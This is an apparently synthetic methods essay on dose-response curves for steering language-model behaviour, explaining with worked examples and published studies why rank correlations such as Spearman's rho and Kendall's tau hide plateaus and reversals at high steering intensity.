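# Dose-response curves in steering language-model behaviour: what rank correlation shows and what it misses at high intensity

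## Doses, responses and the parts of a response curve

A dose-response curve shows the size of an effect at each amount of its cause. Pharmacologists draw such curves for drugs, and language-model researchers draw them for interventions that change a model's behaviour, such as making it more sycophantic or more extraverted. For language models, the *dose* is the controlled intensity of the intervention, and the *response* is the measured amount of the behaviour in the model's output. A *sweep* is an experiment that measures the response at a series of doses.

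A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single output is weak evidence of a dose's effect. The *response curve* gives the expected response at each dose, which researchers estimate by averaging over many questions and many sampled answers. Papers often summarise the curve with a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables agree in how they order cases. A value near 1 means that higher doses went with higher responses, but it doesn't measure how much higher the responses were or show whether the last few doses added anything useful.

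### Three ways to raise the dose

The simplest way to vary the dose is to change the wording of the prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts that set a personality trait at one of nine levels, using qualifiers borrowed from survey forms. For extraversion, level 1 is "extremely introverted", level 4 "a bit introverted", level 5 "neither introverted nor extraverted", level 7 "extraverted" and level 9 "extremely extraverted". Each prompt lists several adjectives at the same level, such as "a bit silent" and "a bit timid", and tells the model to respond in a way that matches the description.

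Other researchers have built the scale differently. *SAC* (2025) uses five levels with hand-picked adjectives for each, so the top level of one trait reads "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses ten levels and tries both a fixed pattern ("a little bit angry", "very angry") and free phrases ("slightly relaxed", "extremely enraged"). All of these doses are ordered, but the spacing between them is unknown, so nobody can say whether the step from "very" to "extremely" is as large as the step from "a bit" to the bare adjective.

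A second method works inside the model. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and replaces the activations h there with

h + αv

where v is the *steering vector* and the number α is the *steering strength*. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes it away from the behaviour. The usual recipe for v starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it or shows its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts the second average from the first: v = μ₊ − μ₋.

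Methods differ in which texts they contrast and which tokens' activations they use. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that fits the behaviour and once in the other letter, and took the activations at the answer letter. The two versions are otherwise identical, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what is irrelevant to the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, generated 500 responses that display a concept and 500 for comparison, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response.

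Unlike "very", α is a real number, and doubling it doubles the displacement of h, but the behaviour does not necessarily double. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Persona Dosing* that a strength coefficient has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". Their dose is the running time of a learned transformation that replaces a fixed vector. To get a mean rating of 60 out of 100 from one model, they had to set that time to 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination.

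The third method shows the model examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) filled the prompt with up to 128 earlier exchanges whose answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and then asked a new question. The dose is the number of examples. Behaviour changed slowly at first, then fast around a transition point, then levelled off. The experiments also varied steering strength, and the two doses were partly interchangeable because the model needed fewer examples to reach the same point with positive steering.

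### Scoring the response

Scoring open-ended text requires a *judge*, a language model or a person who rates how strongly an output shows the behaviour. Jin and colleagues had one model rate every output twice on a scale from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for *coherence*, which is how far the output remains fluent, logical text. The coherence score matters because strong steering can make the text incoherent while the trait rating stays fairly high. Panickssery and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judge only whether the concept was present, so their response variable is the share of outputs that received a yes.

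Language-model judges tend to favour a few round or familiar numbers. One remedy is to average all the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. A judge that puts 60 per cent on "6" and 40 per cent on "7" then yields 6.4 instead of 6. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) compared ways of scoring political texts and found that these weighted ratings agreed better with human judgements than plain ratings did.

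Questionnaires don't require a judge. Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models a 300-item personality test with answers from 1 to 5. They presented each item separately and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* uses a shorter test of 44 items, has the model write out a number for each, and repeats the whole test 20 times. Both methods measure self-reports, which may not match how the model writes. Serapio-García and colleagues checked this by having four models write social media posts under the same prompts. Questionnaire scores and trait ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average. This correlation is strong, but the same set of doses could still produce rather different curves for the two measures.

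When the behaviour is a choice between two answers, the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour can serve as the response. For corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to itself), Panickssery and colleagues found that the larger of their two Llama 2 models gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at +1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a curve that keeps rising on this scale must flatten. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) avoids that limit by using the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers before it converts them into probabilities.

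The last option is to compare outputs in pairs. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two texts was more intense and converted its answers into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A text rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64 per cent of their comparisons. On their anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" scores about 860 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,130. Such a scale has no fixed maximum, but it requires many more calls to the judge. To reduce the number of calls, Zhou and colleagues compared new texts only with similarly rated ones from a library of 300 sentences.

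### One curve and its parts

Take an invented sweep in which a judge rates sycophancy from 0 to 100 while steering strength rises from 0 to 10.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 10 | 11 | 23 | 50 | 71 | 81 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 79 | 52 |

Up to strength 8, the ratings follow the sigmoid Emax model, a formula widely used in pharmacology. *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves* sets out the model in full. With the values chosen here, the formula is rating = 10 + 80α⁴ / (α⁴ + 3⁴). The last two ratings depart from it and represent text that is becoming incoherent.

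The *baseline* is the response at dose zero, here 10. The *onset* is the lowest dose at which the response exceeds the baseline by a stated margin. With a margin of five points, the onset is strength 2. The *local slope* is the change in response per unit of dose at a given dose. It is greatest around strength 3, at about 27 points per unit.

The *ceiling* is the response that the curve approaches as dose grows. In the formula it is 90, the baseline of 10 plus a maximum rise of 80, and no finite strength quite gets there. The *half-maximal dose*, or ED50, produces half of the rise from baseline to ceiling. That is strength 3, where the rating is 50. (Half of the ceiling itself would be 45, which is a different point on the curve; the two coincide only when the baseline is zero.)

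A *plateau* is a range of doses over which the response changes by less than a stated margin, and the *saturation point* is the dose at which the plateau begins. With a margin of five points, the plateau runs from strength 6 to 8. With a margin of ten it begins at 5, and with a margin of two it begins at 7. Because both depend on the margin, a saturation point is hard to use when it is reported without its definition. *Interactions of the protease inhibitor, ritonavir, with common anesthesia drugs* describes an example of a plateau in medicine. Anaesthetists may give the muscle relaxant rocuronium at two or three times the dose that produces 95 per cent of its effect, and at that level a small drop in concentration does not change the effect.

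A *reversal* is a fall in response as dose rises beyond some point. In the table, the reversal begins after strength 8. The standard drug formula cannot describe a reversal because it only rises towards its ceiling, so this is one place where the borrowed vocabulary needs an addition. People who steer models have coined their own terms. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, marks each sweep with a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point.

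Real sweeps can look much like the invented one. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a model towards autonomy on 50 tasks and counted how often it used a tool, such as a web search, instead of asking the user for help. The count rose from a baseline of 0.30 calls per task to 2.10 at strength 2. Going to strength 3 increased the effect only from 1.01 to 1.04 standard deviations. Above strength 5 the model made no tool calls on any task. The curve has a baseline, a rise, a flat stretch and a collapse, but Yap tested too few strengths to show exactly where it turns down.

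### Four questions about a curve

Four questions about a response curve are easy to confuse, but each has a different answer for the invented sweep.

- *Are outputs ordered by dose?* Up to strength 8, perfectly. The curve is *strictly increasing* there, meaning that it rises at every step, and a rank correlation computed on the nine mean ratings equals 1. Over the full range the curve is not even *monotone*, since it changes direction.
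- *How steep is the response here?* That depends on where "here" is. The step from strength 2 to 3 adds 27 points and the step from 7 to 8 adds one.
- *What form does the curve have?* It has an S-shape up to strength 8. A straight line fitted over that stretch has a slope of 11.6 points per unit, which is far too shallow for the middle and far too steep for the top. (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* scores "steerability" by just such a line, fitted over seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.)
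- *Where does it stop rising or turn down?* It levels off at strength 6, under the five-point margin, and falls after 8.

The top end of the curve matters most when choosing a strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that steering always worsens next-token prediction overall, by an amount that grows at first with the square of the strength. They observed the same pattern in real models. On a plateau, extra strength may therefore worsen the text with almost no gain in the target behaviour. Jin and colleagues account for this by selecting the smallest strength when several yield the same rating. They also mark requests outside the measured range as unreachable, which ruled out 14 of 28 requests for one of their three models.

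For an operator who relies on steering to keep a model cautious, raising the strength stops helping once the response reaches its plateau, so no extra caution is available for harder cases. Past the turning point, raising the strength makes the model less cautious. Published sweeps may not reach that far. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range after larger multipliers had degraded the text, and Bigelow and colleagues confined their main analysis to strengths at which behaviour changed monotonically. Both choices suit the purpose of those studies, but the resulting curves cannot show a reversal outside the range they cover.

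## What rank correlation measures and how much plateau or reversal it tolerates

A rank correlation uses each rating's position in a sorted list instead of the rating itself. Three invented curves make the consequences easy to calculate. Each gives the mean rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, at nine evenly spaced doses.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
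| Curve A | 14 | 23 | 32 | 41 | 50 | 59 | 68 | 77 | 86 |
| Curve B | 26 | 50 | 65.4 | 74 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| Curve C | 26 | 50 | 65.4 | 74 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83.3 | 82.5 |

Curve A is the straight line 5 + 9d, where d is the dose. Curve B is 10 + 80d²/(d² + 4), which has a baseline of 10, a ceiling of 90 and a half-maximal dose of 2. The first dose step adds 24 points to B and the last adds 0.9. With a margin of five points, B's plateau starts at dose 6 and covers four of the nine dose levels. Curve C follows B up to dose 7 and then falls slightly.

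### Rho and tau by hand

*Spearman's rho* (ρ) replaces every number with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks, which measures how closely they follow a straight line. When no two values are equal, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n³ − n)

where D is the difference between a level's dose rank and its response rank. If the two orders match, every D is zero and ρ is 1. If they are exact opposites, ΣD² equals (n³ − n)/3 and ρ is −1.

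On curve C, the first six doses have response ranks 1 to 6. Dose 7 has the highest rating, so it takes rank 9, while dose 8 takes rank 8 and dose 9 takes rank 7. The only nonzero rank differences are 2 at dose 7 and −2 at dose 9, so ΣD² is 8. With n = 9, n³ − n is 720, and ρ = 1 − 48/720 = 0.933. Curves A and B rise at every step, so ρ = 1 for both.

*Kendall's tau* (τ) compares doses two at a time. A pair is concordant if the higher dose has the higher response and discordant if it has the lower one. With no ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of doses. Curve C has nine doses and so 36 pairs, of which three are discordant (7 with 8, 7 with 9, and 8 with 9), giving τ = (33 − 3)/36 = 0.833. The probability that a randomly chosen pair is concordant is (τ + 1)/2, which for C is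 33/36, or about 92 per cent.

### Why slope, ceiling and half-maximal dose drop out

Applying a strictly increasing function to every rating in a sweep changes neither ρ nor τ. The function preserves the order of the ratings, including any ties, so ρ stays the same because it depends only on ranks, and τ stays the same because it depends only on the direction of each pair.

This is a standard result. *Geometric Stability* (2026) includes a short proof for rho that covers ties, and *Asymptotic relative efficiency of the Kendall and Spearman correlation statistics* (2022) states the result for both measures. In *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) treat it as a property that researchers have deliberately sought in such measures.

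Curves A and B show the cost. The function

g(y) = 10 + 80(y − 5)² / ((y − 5)² + 324)

converts each rating on A into the rating on B at the same dose: 14 becomes 26, 50 becomes 79 and 86 becomes 86.2. Over this range g is strictly increasing, so any statistic that uses only ranks must have the same value for both curves. Yet A climbs nine points at every step and has neither a ceiling nor a half-maximal dose, while B has both and is nearly flat by the end. No formula can turn ρ = 1 back into a slope, a ceiling or a half-maximal dose, because the same ρ belongs to curves that differ in all of them. More doses or a better judge wouldn't help.

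The spacing between doses does not affect rank correlation either. Relabelling doses 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 leaves ρ and τ unchanged but changes the slope per unit of dose.

Pearson's correlation on the raw ratings does fall when the curve bends, from 1 for A to 0.88 for B and 0.86 for C. But it barely distinguishes a plateau from a slight reversal, and noise around a straight line could lower it just as much. It also doesn't measure slope, since the almost flat line 50 + 0.01d also has a correlation of 1.

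### How much plateau or reversal a high value allows

If the response rises strictly through the lower levels of a sweep and the top k of its n levels have the same expected response, the effect of this plateau on ρ follows from the definition of ρ.

Write V for the sum of squared deviations of the ranks 1 to n from their mean, which is (n³ − n)/12. The Pearson correlation of the ranks is P/√(V × W), where P is the sum of the products of dose-rank and response-rank deviations, and W is the sum of squared deviations of the response ranks. On a strictly increasing curve, P and W both equal V, so ρ is 1. Flattening the top k levels affects only the part of these sums that comes from order within those k levels. That part is (k³ − k)/12, which as a share of V is

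q = (k³ − k) / (n³ − n)

What happens next depends on how the flat stretch appears in the data.

If the k responses are exactly tied, each receives their average rank. The within-plateau part then disappears from both P and W, so each equals (1 − q)V and ρ = √(1 − q).

If noise separates the k responses, they receive different ranks in random order. W still equals V, but the within-plateau part of P averages zero, so ρ averages 1 − q. A single sweep may give a higher or lower ρ.

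If the k responses are fully reversed but all stay above those at the lower levels, the within-plateau part of P becomes negative, so P = (1 − 2q)V and ρ = 1 − 2q.

| Levels in sweep (n) | Flat or reversed at top (k) | Exact ties | Random order (average) | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.957 | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.913 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
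| 9 | 6 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

With nine levels, the top five can be flat and ρ is still 0.913 if they are exactly tied, or 0.833 on average if there is noise. If a ρ of 0.9 counts as evidence of good control, a sweep whose top four levels are indistinguishable will usually pass. A sweep whose top three levels run backwards (curve C) will also pass.

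The tolerance is so large because q is roughly the cube of the plateau's share of the sweep. In a very fine sweep whose upper half is flat, q is about one eighth. ρ is then about 0.94 if the plateau values tie exactly, and averages about 0.88 if noise breaks the ties. If the upper half steadily falls but stays above the lower half, ρ is still about 0.75.

Kendall's tau is somewhat less tolerant. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, k(k − 1)/2 lie within the flat stretch, a share that is roughly the square of the plateau's share. With random order, τ therefore averages 1 − k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For exact ties, researchers usually report tau-b, a version that divides by the geometric mean of two counts: the pairs that differ in dose and the pairs that differ in response. It comes to

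τ_b = √(1 − k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)))

When the top five of nine levels are tied, Kendall's τ-b is 0.85 and Spearman's ρ is 0.913. The difference comes from the formulas, so a τ-b of 0.85 in one paper does not mean worse control than a ρ of 0.91 in another.

How much a reversal lowers either coefficient depends on how many lower-dose ratings the response falls below, not on how many points it falls. Suppose the rating falls by 6.8 points between doses 8 and 9. On line A it falls from 77 to 70.2, which is still above the rating at dose 7, and ρ is 0.983. On curve B it falls from 85.3 to 78.5, below four closely spaced ratings, and ρ is 0.833.

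Larger falls do lower ρ, but the result is hard to interpret. If the response at dose 9 falls to the lowest value in the sweep, the other eight levels each move up one rank and the ninth drops by eight, so ΣD² is 72 and ρ is 0.40. Noise alone could produce that value. Across random orderings of nine levels, ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.35 around zero and reaches 0.40 or more about one time in seven. A reader who sees only "ρ = 0.40" can't tell a strong effect that breaks down at the last dose from a weak or absent one.

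The more doses a sweep includes, the less a collapse at the highest dose lowers ρ. If the score rises at every level until the last, then falls below all the others, ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1), where n is the number of levels. That gives 0 with five levels, 0.40 with nine and 0.70 with nineteen. After a partial collapse, ρ can be high even in a short sweep. In the invented sycophancy sweep with strengths from 0 to 10, the rating falls from 88 to 52 over the last two steps, yet ρ is 0.72, which common rules of thumb label strong.

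### The reply that ties lower the correlation

A plateau lowers ρ below 1 when its values are exactly tied, but the drop is small and easily confused with drops that have other causes.

Exact ties at the top are unusual when the response is an average of many ratings. Curve B is more typical. Each extra dose adds a little, no two averages are equal, and without noise ρ is exactly 1. If noise reorders the upper levels, ρ falls, but it can fall by the same amount when there is no plateau. For example, swapping line A's ratings for doses 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 produces a jagged climb that continues to the last dose, and its ρ is 0.933, the same as for curve C.

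Ties can also come from the scoring. If a judge gives only the ratings 20, 40, 60 and 80, line A becomes four steps covering two, two, three and two doses. Its ρ is then 0.970, lower than the 0.983 of a finely scored curve that is truly flat across its top three doses.

Statisticians generally regard the loss from ties as a defect. Walz and colleagues call it an "attainability problem" because repeated values can keep rho and tau below 1 even when the response never moves against the dose. In their example, a continuous variable determines an outcome with k equally likely steps. Tau without a tie correction is then 1 − 1/k, so a response that rises through four such steps scores 0.75. They discuss two measures that fix this, Somers' D (a version of tau that leaves out pairs with equal outcomes) and their own counterpart for rho. Both equal 1 exactly when the outcome is a non-decreasing function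 of the predictor.

This correction makes sense for comparing forecasts, their main application. In a steering sweep, it removes any remaining sign of the plateau from the score, because a curve that rises once and then stays flat for eight levels also scores 1. A researcher who switches to a tie-corrected coefficient to treat coarse scores fairly therefore learns even less about the effect of high steering intensity.

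### Why a small p-value does not help

The p-value of a rank correlation is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if dose and response were unrelated. For nine levels in perfect order, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/9!, or about 0.0000055. The straight line and the curve that has almost stopped rising both have this p-value. Curve C, which ends in a reversal, has a p-value below 0.001.

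The p-value also depends heavily on the number of observations. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that with four models no rank correlation can reach conventional significance, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0833. With 900 individual answers, 100 at each of nine doses, a ρ of only 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

Epidemiologists have met the same problem when studying exposure to health risks. *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies* found that some papers took a small p-value for trend as proof that risk rose or fell continuously. One had concluded from a p-value for trend of 0.0006 that the risk of a throat cancer kept rising with the number of siblings. The review recommends supplementing trend tests with methods that estimate the curve, such as polynomial regression.

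Three named trend tests may look like an escape from rank correlation, but each tests for the same general upward tendency.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test applies when each dose group contains different outputs. It compares every pair of outputs from different doses, counts the pairs in which the output at the higher dose scores higher, and subtracts the pairs in which it scores lower. The result is the numerator of Kendall's tau when many outputs share each dose.

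Page's test applies when the same questions appear at every dose. It ranks the responses within each question, adds up the ranks for each dose and weights the totals by dose order. Without ties, the result is a rescaled average of the questions' rho values. A significant Page test therefore means the average rho is above zero.

The Cochran–Armitage test is for yes-or-no responses, such as a judge's verdict on whether a concept is present. It gives each dose a numerical score and tests whether the share of yes answers tends to rise with the score. Unlike the other two, it uses the spacing between scores, but it still tests only the overall trend.

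Such tests can't establish that the response rises at every step in dose. The null hypothesis is usually that the response is the same at every dose, and the alternative is that it never falls and rises at least once. Nine doses give eight steps, each of which may be a rise or a flat stretch, so 255 patterns satisfy the alternative. Only one of them rises at every step. Another rises from dose 1 to dose 2 and then stays flat. A curve that turns down fits neither hypothesis, but the test may still reject the null and so appear to support a steady rise. Tests designed to detect a downturn use different hypotheses.

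Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn (2009), in *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies*, explain that a global trend test determines whether a trend exists, and that identifying its likely shape is a further task. For that task, they propose comparing candidate shapes, including a single change point with flat stretches on either side.

### Ranking single answers and ranking averages

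The same sweep can produce very different rank correlations depending on whether you rank every answer or first average the answers at each dose and rank the averages.

If the ratings of individual answers scattered around line A with a standard deviation of 30 points at every dose, Pearson's correlation between dose and rating would be about 0.61. Averaging the ratings of 100 answers at each dose would raise it to about 0.99. Rank correlation would rise similarly. The curve is the same in both cases, but the first correlation is lower because individual ratings at neighbouring doses overlap more. That overlap matters to a user who will receive one answer, but the averages are better evidence of the curve's shape.

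A language-model experiment shows how far the two can diverge. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small models on speech addressed to children. The dose was how many times, from zero to three, a prompt repeated the name of one of two objects. The response was the log probability the model then gave that noun minus the log probability it gave the other. Cacioli grouped the models by size and training length, with 25 combinations of noun pair and model in each group.

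In three of the nine groups, all 25 combinations rose at every step. But tau-b over all the measurements in those groups was only 0.39 to 0.50, because the measurements differed between combinations as well as between doses. With 25 measurements at each of four doses, tau-b cannot exceed 0.87, even if every measurement at a higher dose is greater than every one at a lower dose.

In the same data, two groups had equal correlations but unequal slopes. Both had a tau of 0.391, but in one the response rose by 0.576 per repetition and all 25 combinations rose at every step, while in the other it rose by 0.976 and only 15 did. The group of the largest, longest-trained models had a significant trend (p below 0.0001), yet 13 of its 25 combinations had at least one step where the response did not rise. Cacioli found most such failures at the second and third repetitions, so the trend test was significant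 even though responses at the high end were starting to flatten or reverse. Cacioli could report this because the plan for the experiment required a slope and a count of strictly rising cases alongside tau.

A third procedure calculates ρ separately for each prompt and averages the results. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) used it in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, where they asked models for texts at five levels of qualities such as humour and formality. A judge compared the five texts in pairs, and the researchers ranked them by a score that was in effect each text's number of wins. Calculating ρ within each prompt removes the differences in level between prompts that lowered the pooled tau in Cacioli's data.

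But counting wins also removes the distances between the texts. If the judge's choices are consistent, the scores are always 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. By the table above, the average would be 0.95 if the judge couldn't tell the top two levels apart and chose between them at random, and 0.975 if it declared them tied every time. Several of the averages that Labroo and colleagues report for a single quality lie in or near this range. They could come from five distinct levels with occasional errors, or equally from four distinct levels and a redundant fifth. Labroo and colleagues define a perfect model as one whose outputs are in strictly increasing order, so the size of the steps doesn't matter under their definition.

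### Where rank correlation is the right tool

The data from some sweeps show only order. We don't know how far apart graded wordings are, or how far apart two texts are when a judge has said only which one is stronger. Numbering such levels 1 to 5 and fitting a slope would treat the researcher's numbering as a measurement. A rank correlation avoids this because its value is the same for every numbering that preserves the order. It is useful for first checking whether a control works in the intended direction, or for comparing two methods on the same prompts and levels.

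It also resists outliers. If a misplaced decimal point turns the last rating on line A from 86 into 860, Pearson's correlation falls from 1 to 0.61, while ρ remains 1. If the response at the top dose is instead recorded as the lowest of the nine, ρ falls to 0.40, which is as low as a single bad value can push it when the other eight are in order. ρ resists outliers and ignores slope for the same reason, which is that it uses only the rank of each value.

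A suspected bend in the curve is a weaker reason to choose ranks, although textbooks often recommend ρ or τ over Pearson's correlation when a relationship is monotone but not linear. *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations* (van den Heuvel and Zhan, 2022) constructs families of distributions with such relationships for which Pearson's correlation is the better choice for testing whether the two variables depend on each other. It also gives a family for which the rank measures are better although the relationship is linear.

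The researcher has to check for monotonicity separately, because a low rank correlation doesn't show that dose is irrelevant. Walz and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly over a triangle whose peak lies above the middle of its base. The typical height rises over the first half and falls over the second, so height depends on horizontal position, yet ρ and τ are both zero. A dose sweep could produce the same result if the effect peaks in the middle of the range.

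## Published cases of high correlation with a compressed response

In four published studies of graded requests, the outputs mostly followed the requested order, with correlations of 0.8 or more. Two studies scored personality or emotion on a numeric scale, one had a judge compare texts in pairs, and one had the model choose a number itself. All four also report other results that show what the correlation leaves out.

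### The same correlation with different ranges

Serapio-García and colleagues posted their personality study as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They combined each of the nine prompt levels with 50 short biographies and ran the 300-item test with every combination, so each ρ is calculated from 450 scores. They also reported the median score at the lowest and highest levels. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the two medians can differ by at most 4.

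| Model | Trait | ρ | Median at level 1 | Median at level 9 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Openness | 0.97 | 1.10 | 3.38 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o | Openness | 0.97 | 1.12 | 4.42 | 3.30 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Extraversion | 0.96 | 1.67 | 4.12 | 2.45 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Extraversion | 0.97 | 1.07 | 4.98 | 3.91 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Extraversion | 0.85 | 1.32 | 3.87 | 2.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Extraversion | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 | 0.78 |

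These models are several generations old, but the statistical point doesn't depend on their age. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o have the same ρ for openness and almost the same median at level 1, but they differ at the highest level. When the prompt described the model as extremely creative, extremely curious and so on, GPT-4o mini reached a median of only 3.38, slightly above the test's midpoint of 3, while GPT-4o reached 4.42. The two Flan-PaLM models differ by only 0.01 in ρ but by almost 1.5 points in shift. Llama 2-Chat 7B has a much lower ρ than Flan-PaLM 8B but a slightly larger shift.

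If the biographies barely affect the score, even a small rise puts most of the 450 scores in order. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B Instruct, ρ was 0.80 even though the most extraverted prompt produced a roughly neutral score.

Serapio-García and colleagues call a correlation of 0.80 or more very strong, and eleven of their twelve models reached that value on average. Mistral 7B Instruct was one of the eleven, with an average shift of 0.78 across the five traits. Llama 2-Chat 7B fell short of 0.80, but its average shift was about 1.55, twice that of Mistral 7B Instruct.

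Readers can make these comparisons only because Serapio-García and colleagues reported the shift, which they used as a second criterion of success alongside ρ. For one model, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, they also plotted the distribution of scores at all nine levels, and the distributions move upwards with the requested level.

Their conclusion that the prompts achieved a "granularity of up to nine levels" needs that kind of plot, because ρ alone can't support it. With 50 scores at each of nine levels and no ties, perfect separation would give a ρ of 0.994. If the scores at the top two levels were completely mixed, ρ would still average 0.986. The highest value in the study's tables is 0.98, so none of the correlations rules out a redundant ninth level.

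Flan-PaLM 540B's median score for conscientiousness at level 9 is a further reason to suspect crowding at the top of the scale. The median was 5.00, the maximum the test allows, so at least half of the scores could not have risen even if the model had become more conscientious.

Medians at two levels don't show the shape of the curve either. GPT-4o mini's rise of 2.28 could be eight equal steps of about 0.29, or it could come almost entirely from the first few steps. The tables omit the medians for levels 2 to 8, but anyone could calculate them from the individual scores, which are public.

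The range also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits to extreme levels at once, the shift in openness fell from 3.30 to 2.37 for GPT-4o and from 2.28 to 1.50 for GPT-4o mini. ρ depended on the measure. Flan-PaLM 540B had a ρ of 0.96 for openness on the questionnaire but only 0.47 when an automatic tool rated openness in its social media posts. The table for the posts gives no shifts, so it doesn't show how much the writing changed between the extremes.

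### Requests that produce the same output

Labroo and colleagues stated the requested level as a number in the prompt, such as humour at level 1 out of 4, and explained that 0 meant none and 4 meant the maximum. Three tasks had 75 test items each: arguing for a claim, continuing a story, and turning structured data into a sentence or two. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of texts in both orders.

Gemma 3 12B had a mean ρ of 0.95 for humour in both arguments and stories. As the previous section showed, this is the expected average if the judge can't tell the top two levels apart, but it is also the expected average if the judge can't tell levels 0 and 1 apart. The mean could also be 0.95 if the order were perfect for three quarters of the items and considerably worse for the rest.

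If every item had either a perfect order or a single swap of neighbouring levels, a mean correlation of 0.95 would come with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reported standard deviations are 0.07 for arguments and 0.06 for stories, so some items must have had larger errors, and confusion between the top two levels can't fully explain the imperfect correlation. If the judge preferred level 4 to level 3 in only about half of the items, it could not tell those levels apart. Its verdicts on each pair of levels would show whether this happened.

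In one published example, Llama 3.2 11B was asked to continue a story at five levels of persuasiveness, about a man called Homer who can't enjoy a film because of noisy children. Its texts for levels 2 and 3 are word for word the same. The mean ρ for that combination of model, task and quality was 0.80.

The scoring barely penalises such duplicates. The judge had to choose one text from each pair, but if it chose whichever came first, its two verdicts would cancel and the levels would tie. With the other three levels in order, ρ for that item would still be 0.975.

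When ρ is calculated from five texts at a time, a mean near 1 rules out the possibility that levels often merge. Gemma 3 12B reached a mean of 1.00 for formality in stories, so the judge almost always saw five distinct levels in the right order. But five texts that differed only slightly would get the same score if the judge ranked them correctly.

Llama 3.2 11B's arguments about online privacy suggest how narrow the range of responses can be. At all five levels of persuasiveness, they open with the same sentence, which says it is imperative that governments and technology companies act, even though level 0 was supposed to contain no persuasiveness. The mean ρ for this setting was still 0.81.

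Labroo and colleagues also asked three people whether they agreed with the judge's rankings, and agreement was 14 points out of 18. This supports the order of the texts, but the participants didn't rate how far apart the texts were.

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured the distances directly by asking the model for an action instead of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the instruction "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation" and had to use a software tool to set the share of working time. Tabach tested ten intensity words 30 times each, with the sampling temperature set to zero.

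The ten words produced five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 0.50 in every run. "Moderately" gave 0.45, less than any of the weaker words. The five strongest words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70, with "dramatically" and "drastically" both at 0.70. When Tabach asked for specific numbers instead, the model set them exactly, so it could make fine adjustments, and the repeated values came from how it interpreted the words.

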